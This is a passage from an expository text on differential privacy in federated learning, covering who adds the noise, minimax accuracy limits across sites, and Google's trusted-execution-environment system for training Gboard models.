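Random sampling can reduce the privacy loss further. If each round uses a secret random 1% of the records, most records go unused, and a small $\varepsilon$ for that round falls to about a fiftieth or less. Hospitals can sample their own patients this way, but phones take part only when they are charging and on wi-fi. Daly and colleagues report that Google's phone systems can't sample at random, and that its keyboard models instead use a method that has the server coordinate the noise across rounds.

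Hiding the intermediate models would also help. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (2022) derives much tighter limits on what leaks to attackers who see only the final model. But in federated learning the server and the clients receive a new model every round, so those limits apply only to outsiders.

### Who adds the noise

In central DP, a trusted server receives everyone's data or updates and adds noise before it releases anything. This protects people from other clients and from whoever receives the model, but not from the server. Adding secure aggregation would hide the individual updates from the server, but it would still see their exact sum.

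In federated DP, each site adds noise before it sends anything, so patients need to trust only their own hospital. *Federated Transfer Learning with Differential Privacy* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) defines it by applying the DP inequality to each site's messages in each round, given everything the sites have sent before. In the paper's method, each site also splits its data so that it uses each record in only one round, which prevents a record's privacy loss from adding up across rounds. The Brazilian hospitals would have had to count the privacy loss from every round, because they trained repeatedly on the same patients.

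Local DP is the special case in which each site holds one record. The patient who sometimes lies to the researcher uses it and doesn't have to trust anyone. But every person has to add enough noise to hide a whole record, which makes the combined result much less accurate.

Distributed DP avoids much of this noise. Each client adds only a small amount, and secure aggregation ensures that the server sees only the sum, which contains everyone's noise. Suppose the sum of 1,000 updates needs noise of $10C$. The total of independent noise grows with the square root of the number of clients, so each client can add $0.32C$. This would be too little if the server saw one update by itself, because an attacker with a 1% false positive rate could detect 80% of the time that the client had sent a real update rather than zeros. An attacker who saw only the sum could detect this 1.3% of the time.

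| Form of DP | Who adds the noise | Whom a person must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Central | The server | The server's operator |
| Federated | Each site | Their own site |
| Local | Each person | Only their own device |
| Distributed | Every client, a little each | Their own device, the aggregation protocol and enough of the other clients |

The other clients matter because they might not add their share of the noise. If half of them add none, the noise in the sum falls by about 29%.

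Google has used distributed DP to train the models behind Android's smart text selection. According to Daly and colleagues, the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee, so engineers could only check for memorized data by testing. Central DP gave useful models with better guarantees, but users have to trust the server to add the noise.

### Why an exact estimate never qualifies

All of these methods deliberately add noise. The noise would be unnecessary if combining many records in a fitted model were enough to make it private.

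An exact estimate can't be. Suppose a hospital reports the exact share of its 1,000 patients who tested positive. In $D$, 130 patients are positive, so the hospital always reports 13.0%. In the neighbouring dataset $D'$, one of those patients is negative instead, and the hospital always reports 12.9%. Let $S$ contain only the answer 13.0%. The definition then requires

$$1 \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot 0 + \delta$$

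Increasing $\varepsilon$ doesn't help, because the inequality multiplies $e^\varepsilon$ by zero. The inequality holds only when $\delta = 1$, which would also allow a hospital to publish its entire database.

The same holds for every deterministic procedure whose result depends on the data at all. If two datasets of the same size give different results, one can be turned into the other by replacing one record at a time, and the result must change at some step. The datasets before and after that step are neighbours that an attacker can tell apart with certainty. Fitting a logistic regression exactly is such a procedure. Rounding an average is another, because some neighbouring datasets have averages on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

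Many training methods do use randomness, though, and researchers have asked whether it is enough.

### Drawing one model at random

In Bayesian statistics, fitting a model gives a distribution over its parameters, called the posterior, which gives more probability to parameters that fit the data well. Wang, Fienberg and Smola (2015) proved in *Privacy for Free* that releasing a single random draw from the posterior satisfies DP. The main condition is that the log of the probability the model gives to a record must always lie between $-B$ and $B$. The guarantee is then $\varepsilon = 4B$ with $\delta = 0$.

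The proof compares how likely a draw $\theta$ is before and after one record $x$ changes to $x'$:

$$\frac{p(\theta \mid D')}{p(\theta \mid D)} = \frac{p(x' \mid \theta)}{p(x \mid \theta)} \cdot \frac{m(D)}{m(D')}$$

Here $m$ is the probability of the whole dataset, averaged over the parameter values considered possible beforehand. Changing one record can change each fraction by a factor of at most $e^{2B}$, and multiplying the two bounds gives $e^{4B}$.

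The resulting $\varepsilon$ may be too large to be useful. Suppose a hospital estimates an infection rate that it assumes is between 10% and 90%. The lowest probability the model can give to a patient's result is 0.1, so $B = 2.3$ and $\varepsilon = 9.2$. A closer calculation for this example gives a smaller $\varepsilon$. Each fraction is at most 9, so their product is at most 81 and $\varepsilon$ is about 4.4. At a 1% false positive rate, that still allows a true positive rate of 81%. If the infection rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, the log-probability would have no lower limit and the theorem would give no guarantee.

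The hospital can lower $\varepsilon$ by flattening the posterior before it makes the draw, but this makes the estimate less accurate. In large samples, the variance is $1 + 4B/\varepsilon$ times that of the best ordinary estimate. This factor is 2 without flattening, and about 10 if the hospital flattens the posterior enough to reach $\varepsilon = 1$ in the infection example using the general formula.

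The theorem also assumes an exact draw, which is rarely possible for complicated models. Wang and colleagues show that a nearly exact draw adds a $\delta$ of $(1 + e^\varepsilon)$ times the sampling error. With $\varepsilon = 9.2$, a $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$ would require a sampling error of about one in a billion. Some well-behaved models can be sampled that accurately, but in general even approximate sampling is computationally intractable. A second draw doubles $\varepsilon$, so the method is better suited to a hospital that sends one model than to a hospital that sends a model every round.

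The paper's other result concerns stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a training method that already adds bell-curve noise at each step. If the steps are small enough, this noise also provides DP, and the guarantee covers every intermediate model. The privacy is "free" in the sense that a statistician who wanted this noise anyway doesn't need to add more. Early in training, when steps are larger, the method may need much more noise than usual.

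### Random batches and random starting points

Ordinary training is random too, because programs shuffle the records and often start from random parameters. In *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Hyland and Tople (2019) trained models many times with different random seeds and found that changing the seed nearly always altered the parameters more than changing one record did. They treated this variation as if it were deliberately added noise and calculated an $\varepsilon$ from it.

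For logistic regression, $\varepsilon$ ranged from 3.95 to 23.10 across four datasets. Using the largest measured effect of a record, instead of the largest that theory allows, lowered the range to between 1.25 and 4.22. For neural networks, $\varepsilon$ was above 40.

None of these figures is a proven guarantee. The calculation assumes that the variation follows a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, and its formula is valid only for $\varepsilon$ below 1. Hyland and Tople therefore describe larger values as a way to compare a record's effect with the random variation. The lower range depends on which records they tested. They also assume that the seed stays secret and that the attacker sees only the final model, but a federated server sees an update every round and usually chose the starting parameters.

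A more basic problem is that shuffling can produce only a limited number of updates. Suppose a client holds 600 images and sends the exact gradient on a random batch of 10. If one image changes, the batches that include it will usually give gradients that the original dataset could not have produced. An attacker who knows the other images can recognize such a gradient, and the batch has a 1 in 60 chance of including the changed image. The procedure therefore needs a $\delta$ of at least 1/60, while publishing one of the 600 images at random would need a $\delta$ of only 1/600.

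### Using the other clients as noise

Secure aggregation combines each client's update with many others, so the other clients' random batches could also provide noise. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr, 2024) shows when this could satisfy differential privacy.

They found that, however randomly the clients choose their batches, the sum of their updates can reveal a record unless every gradient that record could produce is a weighted sum of the gradients from the other records in the federation. The condition fails in Elkordy and colleagues' example, where one client's update has nonzero entries in places where all the others have zeros.

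This condition is very hard to meet with large networks. In McMahan and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, 100 clients held 600 images each, so their gradients could span at most 60,000 directions. The larger digit network had 1,663,370 parameters, which left more than 1.6 million directions without noise. A new image's gradient would stand out if it had even a small component in one of them.

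Zhang and colleagues do prove a positive result, but for a different kind of training. Each client multiplies every record's clipped gradient by a random weight drawn from a normal distribution, instead of picking a batch. If the noise from these weights reaches every direction, the sum of the weighted gradients satisfies DP, and $\varepsilon$ depends on the direction with the least noise. A second version of the theorem requires noise only within a smaller set of directions, as long as every possible gradient stays inside it. This condition is more plausible, since the gradients of large networks tend to vary in relatively few directions. But checking it would require collecting the individual gradients, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

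They conclude that clients still need to add noise. Their method adds it only in directions where the natural variation is too small, which reduces the amount needed.

### Whether the guarantee is too cautious

DP protects even against an attacker who knows every record but one, although nobody knows the messages on a million phones. An exact count of positive tests fails the definition completely, yet an ordinary observer learns almost nothing from it about any one patient. Guarding against such a strong attacker can make a model less accurate. In *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, the pharmaceutical companies found this loss unacceptable and relied on secure aggregation and legal controls instead.

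Some researchers have proposed weaker definitions that take the attacker's uncertainty into account, and exact statistics can satisfy some of these. Using such a definition requires deciding what attackers don't know. *Differential Privacy* (2014), a paper on how to choose $\varepsilon$, argues that this is so hard to judge that it is better to assume nothing. Federated learning supports this argument because well-informed attackers are plausible there. When two hospitals train together, each knows all the records except the other's. A malicious server can suppress every update but one, which removes the uncertainty that a weaker definition relies on.

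Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii (2024) raise a different objection in *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy*. They argue that the focus on worst cases leaves organizations facing some of the difficult questions that DP was supposed to avoid. An organization still has to decide how much one person may contribute, what counts as a neighbouring dataset, and how to limit the total privacy loss as releases accumulate. A hospital that retrains its model every month must choose whether to count the loss for a long-term patient over a year or over a lifetime. It can use the mathematics to work out what each option would guarantee, but not to choose between them.

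### What a large ε means

An $\varepsilon$ of 10 rules out little by itself, but a system that reports it may have a much stronger guarantee, because a single pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ describes only one point on a curve. With bell-curve noise and $\mu = 1$, an attacker with a 1% false positive rate can identify at most 9.2% of members. The same system satisfies DP with $\varepsilon = 4.4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, but someone who knew only those two numbers would calculate a limit of 81%.

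Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, found the same problem with a published image classifier. At a 10% false positive rate, the full analysis limits the true positive rate to 61%, but the reported pair would allow 99.95%. They recommend reporting $\mu$ instead, which almost perfectly described the guarantees of the systems they examined.

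The best-known large $\varepsilon$ is 19.61, with $\delta = 10^{-10}$, which the US Census Bureau reported for its 2020 redistricting data. The Bureau had originally stated this guarantee in another form of DP. In *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) used the original form to calculate that, at a 1% false positive rate, the guarantee limits attackers as much as an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.25 would. That is much stronger protection than 19.61 suggests, but it still allows a true positive rate of about 70%.

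These are limits on the best possible attack, and most real attacks will do worse. However, Gomez and colleagues note that tests have come close to the limits for DP-SGD when the attacker could choose the entire training dataset, though such datasets are often highly artificial.

Comparing two values of $\varepsilon$ can also mislead. Gomez and colleagues show that a system with $\varepsilon = 8$ at $\delta = 10^{-9}$ can be more private in every respect than one with $\varepsilon = 6$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) wanted DP claims to also state, among other things, who adds the noise and whether the guarantee covers a record or a person. For someone who has typed 1,000 messages, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 for each message guarantees only an $\varepsilon$ of 100 overall, which is far weaker protection than an $\varepsilon$ of 5 for everything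 on their phone.

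## What formal privacy costs in distributed estimation

The noise that differential privacy requires also makes estimates less accurate. If every hospital or company must add noise to whatever it sends, how accurate can the combined estimate be?

A single example can't settle this. A program that ignores the data and always answers 50,000 is perfectly private, and it is exactly right whenever the true average salary happens to be 50,000. Statisticians therefore judge a method by its worst case, meaning the population on which its expected error is largest. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve. In symbols, it is

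$$\inf_{Q}\ \inf_{\hat\theta}\ \sup_{P}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta - \theta(P))^2\big]$$

Here $P$ is the population, $\theta(P)$ is the quantity to estimate, $Q$ is the method the sites use to make their messages private, and $\hat\theta$ is the server's estimate from those messages. The "sup" means the risk is taken over the worst population, and each "inf" means it is taken over the best choice of method. The minimax rate is how this risk changes with the amount of data and with $\varepsilon$, ignoring constant factors and usually logarithms.

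### 1,000 salaries at ten companies

Suppose ten companies with 100 employees each want to estimate the average salary in their industry under DP with $\varepsilon = 1$. They clip every salary to between 0 and 100,000, so replacing one employee changes the salary in that record by at most 100,000. They add noise from a Laplace distribution whose scale is the largest change one employee can cause, divided by $\varepsilon$. This satisfies DP with $\delta = 0$, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$ times the scale.

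Under central DP, a trusted server has all 1,000 salaries. One employee can move the average by at most 100, so the noise has a standard deviation of 141. Under federated DP, one employee can move a company's average by 1,000, so each company adds noise with a standard deviation of 1,414. The noise is independent across the ten companies, so averaging their results divides it by $\sqrt{10}$, to 447. Under local DP, each employee adds noise of about 141,400 to their own salary, and averaging the 1,000 noisy salaries reduces it to 4,472.

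Even without noise, the estimate would have some error, because these 1,000 people are only a sample of the industry. If salaries have a standard deviation of 20,000, that sampling error is typically 632.

| Form of DP | Noise in the final average | Total error, with sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 632 |
| Central | 141 | 648 |
| Federated | 447 | 775 |
| Local | 4,472 | 4,517 |

Central DP barely changes the error here, federated DP raises it by about a fifth, and local DP makes it seven times as large. With $K$ sites of $n$ records each, federated noise is $\sqrt{K}$ times central noise. Each site has to hide a person among $n$ records instead of $nK$, which takes $K$ times as much noise, and averaging over the sites reduces the noise only by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$. By the same reasoning, local noise is $\sqrt{n}$ times federated noise. Li and colleagues show that the errors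 of the best possible methods for estimating an average also differ by these factors, apart from logarithms, when $\varepsilon$ is at most about 1.

The factor of $\sqrt{K}$ comes from not trusting the server. Distributed DP can avoid most of it by using secure aggregation to hide the individual averages, which lets each company add noise of about 447 instead of 1,414.

Phones are in a worse position than companies because a phone usually holds only one person's data. Under a guarantee that covers the whole person, a phone counts as a site with a single record. Without a trusted server or secure aggregation, phones therefore need as much noise as under local DP. At $\varepsilon = 1$, reducing the noise in the average salary to 141 would take a million phones.

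### How many records a site is worth

Sites usually differ in size. Li and colleagues found that if all sites sample the same population and site $k$ has $n_k$ records, the best achievable error for an average is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_k \min(n_k,\ n_k^2\varepsilon^2)}}$$

measured in standard deviations of the data. Without privacy, the sum would simply be the total number of records. With privacy, each site contributes an effective number of records, which may be smaller than its real number.

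The formula follows from comparing two kinds of error. The average of $n$ records has a sampling variance of about $1/n$, and the noise adds a variance of about $1/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$. The larger variance determines how many records the site effectively contributes. The two are equal when $n = 1/\varepsilon^2$, which is 100 records for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. At that $\varepsilon$, a site with 1,000 records still counts as about 1,000, a site with 50 counts as about 25, and a single record counts as about 0.01.

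The same 1,000 records can therefore be worth very different amounts, depending on how many sites hold them. The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| Sites | Records per site | Effective records in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 50 | 500 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 |

The server should also weight sites by their effective records. If one hospital has 1,000 patients and another has 50, the right weights at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ are 1,000 to 25, because the smaller hospital's average contains proportionally more noise.

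The omitted constants can matter a great deal. Ten companies with 100 employees each are exactly at the threshold for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but the noise in their average salary would be 4,472, seven times the sampling error. The ratio is this large because the clipping range is five times the standard deviation of salaries, and Laplace noise adds another factor of $\sqrt{2}$. For these salaries, the two errors are equal at about $50/\varepsilon^2$ records per company, or 5,000. The companies also need to know a sensible clipping range in advance. In Li and colleagues' method, each site uses half of its $\varepsilon$ to find one, which doubles the noise in its average.

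In a regression with $d$ coefficients, a site with $n_k$ records has an effective sample size of about $n_k^2\varepsilon^2/d$ when privacy noise dominates, instead of $n_k^2\varepsilon^2$. A gradient with $d$ entries of ordinary size has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, so hiding one record takes $\sqrt{d}$ times as much noise in every entry. With 50 coefficients and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a site with 1,000 records counts as about 200, and privacy noise dominates sampling error until the site has 5,000 records.

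Auddy, Peng and Paul (2026), in *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, derive nearly the same formula for a wider class of models, including logistic regression, with the Gaussian DP parameter $\mu$ in place of $\varepsilon$. The Brazilian hospitals' logistic regression had 23 parameters. At $\mu = 0.1$, a hospital with 810 patients, the study's average, would count as having about 285 patients, and the hospital with 86 patients, which gained the most from federated learning, would count as having about three.

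One remedy is to merge sites before they add noise. *Differentially Private Distributed Inference for Multicenter Clinical Studies* (Papachristou and Rahimian, 2024) simulated a genetic study of 25,000 people at 84 New York City hospitals that belong to 16 parent organizations. When the organizations took part instead of the individual hospitals, the study had stronger privacy, more statistical power and less communication. If all sites were equally large, going from 84 to 16 would cut the noise in an average by a factor of about 2.3. But patients then have to trust the whole organization with their records, not just their own hospital.

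### Why extra rounds can make a model worse

Computing an average takes one message from each client, but training most models takes several rounds. To keep the total privacy loss the same, a client that sends $T$ gradients computed on the same records must add $\sqrt{T}$ times as much noise to each as it would to a single gradient. Clients have to choose $T$ in advance because the noise level depends on it.

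More rounds therefore bring the model closer to the best fit but also add more noise. In Auddy and colleagues' simulations of logistic regression, the error first fell and then rose as the number of rounds increased. With $\mu = 2$, it rose sharply after about 100 rounds.

FedAvg saves rounds but keeps the consistent errors that small sites make when they fit models separately. When Auddy and colleagues divided 20,000 records among more and more clients, FedAvg's error grew fastest. Two alternatives did better. One starts FedSGD from the average of the clients' private fits, so it needs fewer rounds. The other, FedNewton, averages the local fits once and then has each client take a single step that uses second derivatives. It comes close to the best possible accuracy in two rounds if the number of clients is well below $N^{2/3}$, where $N is the total number of records. For 20,000 records,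 that limit is about 740 clients, ignoring constants.

This noise protects clients from the server. The guarantee is stronger against an outsider who sees only the combined results, because those contain noise from every client. Auddy and colleagues show that, in FedSGD with $m$ clients, a guarantee of $\mu$ against the server becomes $\mu/\sqrt{m}$ against an outsider. This holds most directly when the clients are equally large. With 100 clients, $\mu$ is ten times smaller against an outsider.

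### Why no cleverer method can avoid the cost

Neither better noise nor a better way of combining messages can beat these rates. The proof starts with two industries whose salaries have the same spread but whose averages differ by $\Delta$ standard deviations. If the companies' messages look almost the same for both industries, nobody can tell which industry the messages came from. Any estimate must then be wrong by at least $\Delta/2$ standard deviations for one of the industries a good part of the time.

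DP limits how much the messages can differ between the two industries. Replacing a share of the records roughly proportional to $\Delta$, or about $n\Delta$ records at each company, turns a sample from one industry into a sample from the other. Each replacement changes the probability of any message by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, so all of them together change it by a factor of at most about $1 + x$, where $x = n\varepsilon\Delta$ is small.

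One such message is very weak evidence, since it is almost as likely to point to the wrong industry as to the right one. Telling the industries apart is like detecting that a coin lands heads with probability $(1+x)/2$, which takes about $1/x^2$ tosses. With $K$ companies, the industries remain hard to distinguish as long as $Kx^2$ is below 1, or

$$\Delta < \frac{1}{n\varepsilon\sqrt{K}}$$

This matches the error that federated DP adds in Li and colleagues' formula. The added error is $1/(nK\varepsilon)$, as in central DP, when a single site holds all $nK$ records, and rises to $1/(\varepsilon\sqrt{nK})$, as in local DP, when every site holds one record.

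Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright developed the argument for local DP in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates* (2013) and *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (2016). The ordinary data-processing inequality shows only that a message contains no more information than the data. Under local DP, a much stronger version holds, and when $\varepsilon$ is small, each message carries very little information about the population. Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026), in *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, combine this technique with the counting of replaced records to get the federated limit. The limit also holds when sites see earlier sites' messages before sending their own.

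For models with many parameters, the proofs use Fisher information instead of comparing two populations. Li et al. and Auddy et al. show that privacy limits the information in a site's messages, then use the van Trees inequality to convert that limit into a minimum error. Privacy noise therefore reduces the same information that Liu and Ihler tracked when they measured the loss from combining local fits.

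### Sites that differ from one another

Real hospitals treat different kinds of patients, so another hospital's data may be misleading as well as noisy. Li and colleagues measure this by $h$, the largest difference between the true value at the hospital that wants the estimate and the true values at the others that it uses. If that hospital has $n_0$ patients, the best achievable error for an average is of order

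$$\min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_0}} + \frac{1}{n_0\varepsilon},\ \ h + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_k \min(n_k,\ n_k^2\varepsilon^2)}}\right)$$

A hospital can use only its own patients and publish the result under differential privacy, or it can combine data and accept an error of up to $h$ that adding more hospitals cannot remove.

Suppose 100 hospitals have 100 patients each and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Ignoring constants, a hospital working alone has an error of 0.2 standard deviations. If the others differ from it by at most 0.05, combining the data reduces the error to 0.06. If they differ by 0.3, the hospital is better off alone.

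Hospitals rarely know $h$, so Li and colleagues' method compares each site's private estimate with the target site's and drops those too far away. They tested it on exam scores from seven academic programmes with about 2,800 students each. When they corrupted one programme's scores, the method remained accurate on the other six, while federated and central DP without the check did poorly. The check works less well when sites differ moderately, because privacy noise hides differences large enough to reduce accuracy. In their simulations, the error rose as the sites became more different, then fell once the method could detect the misleading ones.

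Ng and colleagues allow some sites to send estimates based on arbitrary data. If a fraction $c$ of the sites are corrupted and all sites have $n$ records, the corruption adds a squared error of order $c^2/n$. This error shrinks as sites grow because averages of many records from uncorrupted sites lie close together, so a corrupted estimate has to stay close to them to go unnoticed. When sites are equally large and have the same $\varepsilon$, the total error is about the largest of the sampling, privacy and corruption errors, so protecting against corruption may not increase it.

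This changes when sites differ in size. Suppose 1,000 hospitals have 100 patients each, a billion phones hold one record each, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and 10% of sites are corrupted. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Ng and colleagues' formula gives these squared errors:

| Conditions | Best source | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, no corruption | Phones | 0.00001 |
| Corruption, no privacy | Hospitals | 0.0001 |
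| Both | Hospitals | 0.001 |

The phones give an excellent estimate when privacy is the only requirement, because there are so many of them. But a corrupted phone can send almost anything without standing out from the others, so corruption alone gives the phones' estimate a squared error of 0.01, and adding more phones doesn't reduce it. When the estimate must be both private and robust to corruption, the best one uses only the hospitals, and it is worse than the best estimate under either requirement alone.

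### Estimating a curve instead of a few numbers

Researchers may want to estimate how average blood pressure changes with age without assuming that the curve follows a formula such as a straight line. This is called nonparametric regression, and the statistician has to choose how much detail to estimate.

Suppose the estimate uses $D$ pieces to describe a curve with smoothness $\alpha$, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has. For $m$ sites of $n$ records, the squared error is about

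$$D^{-2\alpha} + \frac{D}{mn} + \frac{D^2}{mn^2\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term is the detail that $D$ pieces miss, the second is sampling error and the third is privacy noise. The third grows with $D^2$ for the same reason that a regression with more coefficients needs more noise. The best $D$ balances the terms, which leads to the rate that Cai, Chakraborty and Vuursteen (2024), in *Optimal Federated Learning for Nonparametric Regression with Heterogeneous Distributed Differential Privacy Constraints*, prove to be optimal apart from logarithms:

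$$\left(\frac{1}{mn}\right)^{2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)} + \left(\frac{1}{mn^2\varepsilon^2}\right)^{\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

With a million records, $\alpha = 1$ and no privacy, the estimate can use about 100 pieces and has a squared error of about 0.0001. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 100 sites with 10,000 records each can match that error. With 1,000 sites of 1,000 records, the best estimate uses about 56 pieces and the error roughly triples. If a million people each hold one record, the estimate can use only about ten pieces, and the error is 100 times as large as without privacy. Cai and colleagues also show that when one site is much larger than the rest, its data alone can be enough to reach the optimal rate.

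Some studies measure each person many times, for instance by recording blood pressure throughout the day. *Optimal estimation in private distributed functional data analysis* (Xue, Lin and Yu, 2026) studies this case under a privacy guarantee that covers all of a person's measurements together. More measurements per person make the estimate of the average daily curve more accurate, but with $S$ hospitals and $n$ people at each, the squared error can't fall below about $1/(Sn) + 1/(Sn^2\varepsilon^2)$, however often the hospitals measure. The paper's method comes close to the best possible accuracy by adding less noise to the fine details of the curve, where one person's data can change the result only slightly.

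The best amount of detail depends on how smooth the curve is, which nobody knows in advance. Without privacy, a method can learn this from the data and still achieve the optimal rate for the error over the whole curve. Cai, Chakraborty and Vuursteen (2025), in *The Cost of Adaptation under Differential Privacy*, prove that this is impossible under DP. They study the estimation of a probability density, such as the distribution of patients' ages, and show that not knowing the smoothness replaces $mn^2\varepsilon^2$ in the privacy term with

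$$\frac{mn^2\varepsilon^2}{\log N}$$

where $N = mn$. For a million records, $\log N$ is about 14, so the loss is the same as if $\varepsilon$ were 3.7 times smaller. Earlier methods lost more because they added enough noise to protect a separate estimate for every possible level of smoothness. The 2025 method instead has each site send one set of noisy numbers, from which the server chooses the level of detail.

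Even without privacy, estimating the curve at one point, such as the density at age 80, carries a logarithmic penalty when the curve's smoothness is unknown. DP adds another penalty inside the privacy term, a factor of $\log^2 N$ for a single central server but only $\log N$ when there are many sites.

### How far the theory reaches

These results describe idealized problems. In several, each site uses new records in every round. A hospital with 86 patients would then have only eight or nine patients per round over ten rounds. Auddy and colleagues' methods reuse records, but their proof of the lower limit assumes new ones in each round.

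Most of the rates also assume light-tailed data, in which extreme values are very rare. Incomes are heavy-tailed. If a few people earn millions, clipping their incomes biases the average, but widening the range to include them requires more noise. Ng and colleagues quantify this. Suppose ten sites have 1,000 records each and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. For bell-curve data, the squared error from privacy is about 0.00001, well below the sampling error of 0.0001. If the data are known only to have a finite variance, the privacy error can be about 0.003, which is 30 times the sampling error. Without privacy, such heavy tails would not change the rate.

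Logarithmic factors can also be large in practice. Li and colleagues' guarantee for regression includes the factor $\log^2(N/\eta)$, where $\eta$ sets how often the guarantee may fail. With 10,000 records and $\eta = 0.01$, that factor is about 190. The method does much better than the guarantee in their simulations, where its error fell between those of central and local DP, as the theory predicts. But each simulated site had at least 20,000 records for a regression with 20 coefficients, which few hospitals could match.

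The theory is furthest from practice for neural networks. The regression formula doesn't apply to them because it measures the distance to a single best set of parameters, whereas very different parameters can make a neural network predict equally well. Its proofs also require a bowl-shaped loss with one lowest point. If we applied the formula anyway to McMahan and colleagues' larger digit network, a client's 600 images would count as about 0.2 of a record at $\varepsilon = 1$, because the network has 1.66 million parameters. That would make private training look hopeless. Auddy and colleagues trained image networks with versions of their methods, but they state that their bounds do not hold for these networks.

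## Whether the data need to stay on the device

Central differential privacy adds the least noise for a given ε, but people have to trust whoever runs the server. Google has tried to remove that need for trust from Gboard, its Android keyboard. For some Gboard models, phones now encrypt the training data and upload it to servers designed to stop Google from reading it. This gives up the feature that originally defined federated learning, which was keeping the raw data on the device.

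### From updates to encrypted records

When Google announced federated learning for its keyboard in 2017, it promised that "All the training data remains on your device", according to the text reproduced in Constellation Research's *Google's New Approach for Machine Learning Focuses on User Privacy, Efficiency*. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes how each round used updates from hundreds to thousands of phones. At first, nothing formally limited what an update could reveal.

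Google later added secure aggregation and central DP. Daly and colleagues report that by 2024 Google had launched more than thirty Gboard language models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$. They also state these guarantees in zCDP, another form of DP, whose single parameter $\rho$ equals $\mu^2/2$ for bell-curve noise. The models' values of $\rho$ ran from 0.0144 to 1.86, so $\mu$ ran from about 0.17 to 1.93. An attack with a 1% false positive rate could therefore identify at most 1.6% of the phones that helped train the most private model, and at most 35% for the least private one.

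Those limits hold only if the server adds the noise. Phone owners could inspect the software on their own phones with a lot of effort, but they could not check what Google's servers ran. Distributed DP avoids this problem, but Google's version added too little noise for a meaningful guarantee.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is another way to check the server. It is hardware that runs a program on data the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The processor encrypts the program's memory and can sign a report that identifies exactly which software it loaded. Producing this report is called attestation.

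Google has used TEEs to find words missing from the keyboard's dictionary. Phones encrypt and upload the unknown words that people type, and a program in a TEE counts them and adds noise. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* reports 3,600 new Indonesian words in two days, with an ε of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, per device per week. A phone that contributes for ten weeks has a total ε of about 11 if the weekly values are simply added.

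*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google now trains keyboard models in the same way.

### What a phone checks before it uploads

The system builds a chain of trust from the phone to the program that will eventually read its data:

1. An engineer writes the training program in Python. Google publishes it in a public log, along with fingerprints of the software that will run it. Together these form the access policy.
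2. The phone gets an encryption key from a key management service, which itself runs in TEEs. It checks the signed report on the service's software, and checks that the public log lists both that software and the access policy.
3. The phone encrypts its data, ties the data to the policy and uploads them. It has no further work to do.
4. Google later starts the training program in another TEE. The key service compares that TEE's signed report with the policy and releases the decryption keys only if they match.
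5. This TEE checks the other TEEs that will share the work and opens encrypted channels to them.
6. The program trains the model, adds noise and releases the result, which Google can read.

The log is public so that Google can't show one phone a harmless policy and another a harmful one (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, 2025).

An operator might also try to remove the noise by running the program many times. Averaging 100 runs with fresh noise would cut the noise to a tenth. To prevent this, the key service records how far each program has got. If a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206, it can restart from the end of any round from 200 to 205. It can't restart from an earlier round, because it would then release a second noisy version of the round 200 model. The operator can't erase the record by restarting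 the whole service, because that would destroy the decryption keys too.

Key expiry is one of the weaker protections. The keys expire after a set period, such as 30 days, but a TEE has no clock it can trust. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), which describes the system's original design, acknowledges that an operator who supplies an old time could keep data readable for longer than promised.

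Engineers can also load a secret processing step while the program runs. The DP guarantee can still hold if the public program afterwards limits each phone's contribution and then adds noise. But outsiders can't see what the secret step looks for, so they can check that the results are anonymous more easily than they can check what Google wants to learn. If the step picked out medical terms, for example, Google could learn how common they are among its users without learning who typed them.

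Eichner and colleagues say that a published policy could still give inadequate privacy if it were malicious or careless, but that users and auditors would be able to detect this. Detection protects people only if somebody reads the log.

### What Google gained

The new system reached more phones. To train a Japanese model on the old system, Google ran 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones each over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. With the new system, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

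This also improves privacy. Both runs had about 19.5 million places to fill (3,000 rounds of 6,500). The old system filled them from 8.5 million phones, so each phone took part 2.3 times on average, while the new one had 17.8 million uploads and used each 1.1 times on average. The old system also favored phones that were available often or at unpopular times, while the new one used every upload about equally.

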